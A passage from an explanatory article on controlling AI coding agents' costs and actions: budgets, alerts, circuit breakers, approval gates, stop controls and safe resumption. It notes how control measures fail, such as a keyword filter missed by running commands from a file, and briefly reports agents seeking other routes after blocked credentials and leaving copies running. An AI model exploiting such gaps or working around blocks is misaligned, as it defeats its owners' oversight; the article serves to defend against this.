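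A program can prevent this by reserving the most a call could cost before making it, then returning what the call didn't use. *Token Budgets* goes further by using the Rust programming language's compiler to reject code that gives part of a budget to a sub-agent and then spends the same part again. This design mainly protects against programmers' mistakes, since the paper acknowledges that a correctly written counter would enforce the same cap.

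A budget also doesn't limit usage that the software can't price. In Docker's software, a model with no listed price adds nothing to the money total, although the program displays a warning. A token cap would still count that model's use, but neither limit would count rented cloud machines like those the DN42 agent used.

Docker's budget applies to a single session, so a scheduled job that started a new session every five minutes would get a new budget each time. Only an account-wide budget would cover all the sessions.

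### Alerts and automatic refills

An alert only tells someone about a problem, while a halt ends the run even if nobody reads the alert. Lichtenberg reports that Branden Jenkins, the Maxio chief executive who found the $1,000 loss at dinner, paid for the coding sessions from a prepaid wallet set to refill by $1,000 from a card whenever it ran out. An empty wallet would have stopped the agent. The automatic refills removed that limit and left him with less protection than an alert, because the run could continue until he happened to check the cost.

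The agent refilled the wallet because Jenkins had configured it to. Maxio's staff have to ask for approval when they reach a limit, but Jenkins had none. Jenkins also attributes part of the waste to chatting with the AI and approving ideas that led nowhere, so a duplicate detector or turn cap might not have saved much of the money.

Delays in billing data make alerts weaker still. If an agent spends $500 an hour and the billing data is 24 hours old, an alert set at $1,000 goes off after the agent has spent $13,000. The scaffold can avoid this delay by counting tokens as each response arrives.

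When Codex's shared token budget falls past chosen thresholds, the program adds a message to each agent's context with the number of tokens left, and it repeats the number after compaction. This gives the agents a chance to finish up. But Vaughan found that, as of September 2026, Codex had no command for users to check the balance, so the model could be warned that the budget was almost gone without the owner knowing.

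### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service after too many have failed. For example, it might block all calls for five minutes after five failures, then let one through as a test. A retry cap of three attempts per agent still lets 1,000 agents send 3,000 requests to a dead database. If all the agents share a breaker, the database receives little more than the requests already in progress and an occasional test.

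The breaker reacts only to failures, so it wouldn't stop Funnel's successful queries or an agent that successfully deletes the wrong files. It also doesn't stop the agents from calling the model to discuss why the database is unavailable.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, treats excessive use and spreading failures as separate risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes "unbounded consumption", which covers attacks that run up a victim's bill. Its 2026 list for agentic applications includes "cascading failures", where one fault spreads through connected agents. A spending limit addresses the first risk, but a fault can still spread through agents that are all within their budgets.

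### Approval before irreversible actions

An action such as a payment or deletion can do all its damage at once, so the limit has to apply before the first one. When the model requests such an action, the scaffold can pause and wait for a person to approve it.

A scaffold can block a dangerous action only if it detects it. Anthropic's documentation includes an example script that blocks database changes by searching each shell command for words such as DELETE and UPDATE. Only the second of the page's two versions of the script includes REPLACE and MERGE, which can also change data. Both versions would miss a command that runs database instructions from a file, because the forbidden words are in the file, not in the command. Giving the agent a read-only database account is safer.

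Approval also requires someone to be present and paying attention. At ten seconds each, 900 deletion requests take two and a half hours to review, so many people will start approving them without reading or grant permission for the whole session. In Claude Code, a session-long permission granted to one background sub-agent also applies to the main conversation.

When a Codex run can't ask a person, an action that needs new approval fails, and the program reports the error to the parent agent. Blocking the action is a sensible default, but the agent may retry it or look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials didn't work.

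### Stopping an agent from outside

An external stop control doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In Claude Code, if the main agent stopped a sub-agent, it can restart it by sending it a message. If the user stopped the sub-agent, the program blocks the message and notifies the main agent of the cancellation.

Products differ in what users can stop. OpenAI's September documentation describes a panel in code editors that lets users stop all running sub-agents. In the web version of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for office tasks, the sidebar lists sub-agents but doesn't let users stop a particular one.

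An owner can limit further damage from anything the agent leaves running by revoking the credentials it uses. This also blocks any undiscovered copies of the agent that rely on the same credentials.

### What tighter limits cost

Any limit that stops stuck agents will also end some useful runs. An ordinary overnight limit would have ended the 19-day MirrorCode run on its first day. Docker recommends leaving a little headroom but does not say how many successful runs a given limit would cut off.

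An owner can estimate the effect of a turn cap from old runs. Suppose 990 of 1,000 successful runs finished within 80 turns, and stuck runs typically continue for 400. An 80-turn cap would cut off the other ten successful runs. With the context sizes from the earlier example, it would reduce the input of each stuck run from about 168 million tokens to 8 million. The owner could rerun the ten long jobs with a higher cap and still save a lot.

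The calculation is less reliable if the old runs were also capped, because jobs that needed more turns would appear as failures. New models and harder tasks also change how many turns a successful run needs.

Frequent interruptions encourage people to raise a limit or turn it off. Docker's turn limit lets the user choose to continue, while going past its budget requires editing the settings. Requiring an edit makes a careless increase less likely, but it is inconvenient for someone whose agent was one turn from finishing.

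### Resuming half-finished work

A sudden stop can leave work half done. Suppose an agent has to pay 312 refunds of $40 each, and a limit ends the run after 140. If the next run starts from the top of the list, it pays those 140 customers twice and overpays them by $5,600.

A checkpoint, a saved record of the work done so far, lets the next run start at refund 141. But if the agent pays a refund and stops before recording it, the next run pays it again. If the agent records the refund first and stops before paying, the customer never gets the money.

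Payment services accept unique keys, called idempotency keys, that prevent duplicate refunds if each key is derived from the order number rather than from the tool call. The agent can then record a refund after paying it, and if the record is missing, the next run can safely send the same request again. Services may discard old keys, so an agent that resumes weeks later should check the payment history first.

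The scaffold can leave fewer jobs half-finished by reserving part of the token budget for an orderly shutdown. With a budget of 500,000 tokens, it might refuse new sub-agents after 400,000, tell the agents to save their work after 450,000, and end the run at 500,000. Agents may ignore the instruction to save, so the scaffold has to be able to end the run without their cooperation.

When Claude Code resumes a sub-agent, it restores the agent's full history, including earlier tool calls and results. This helps the agent continue useful work, but it also brings back the failed calls, which made a repeat more likely in Gumaan's experiments. An agent that was stuck may do better with a new context containing the checkpoint and a short description of the failure.

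When a session resumes, the scaffold should also restore the amount already spent. Vaughan's summary of *Token Budgets* mentions sessions that lost this figure when they resumed and started again with a full budget. A run with a $100 limit that stopped and resumed nine times this way could spend $1,000.
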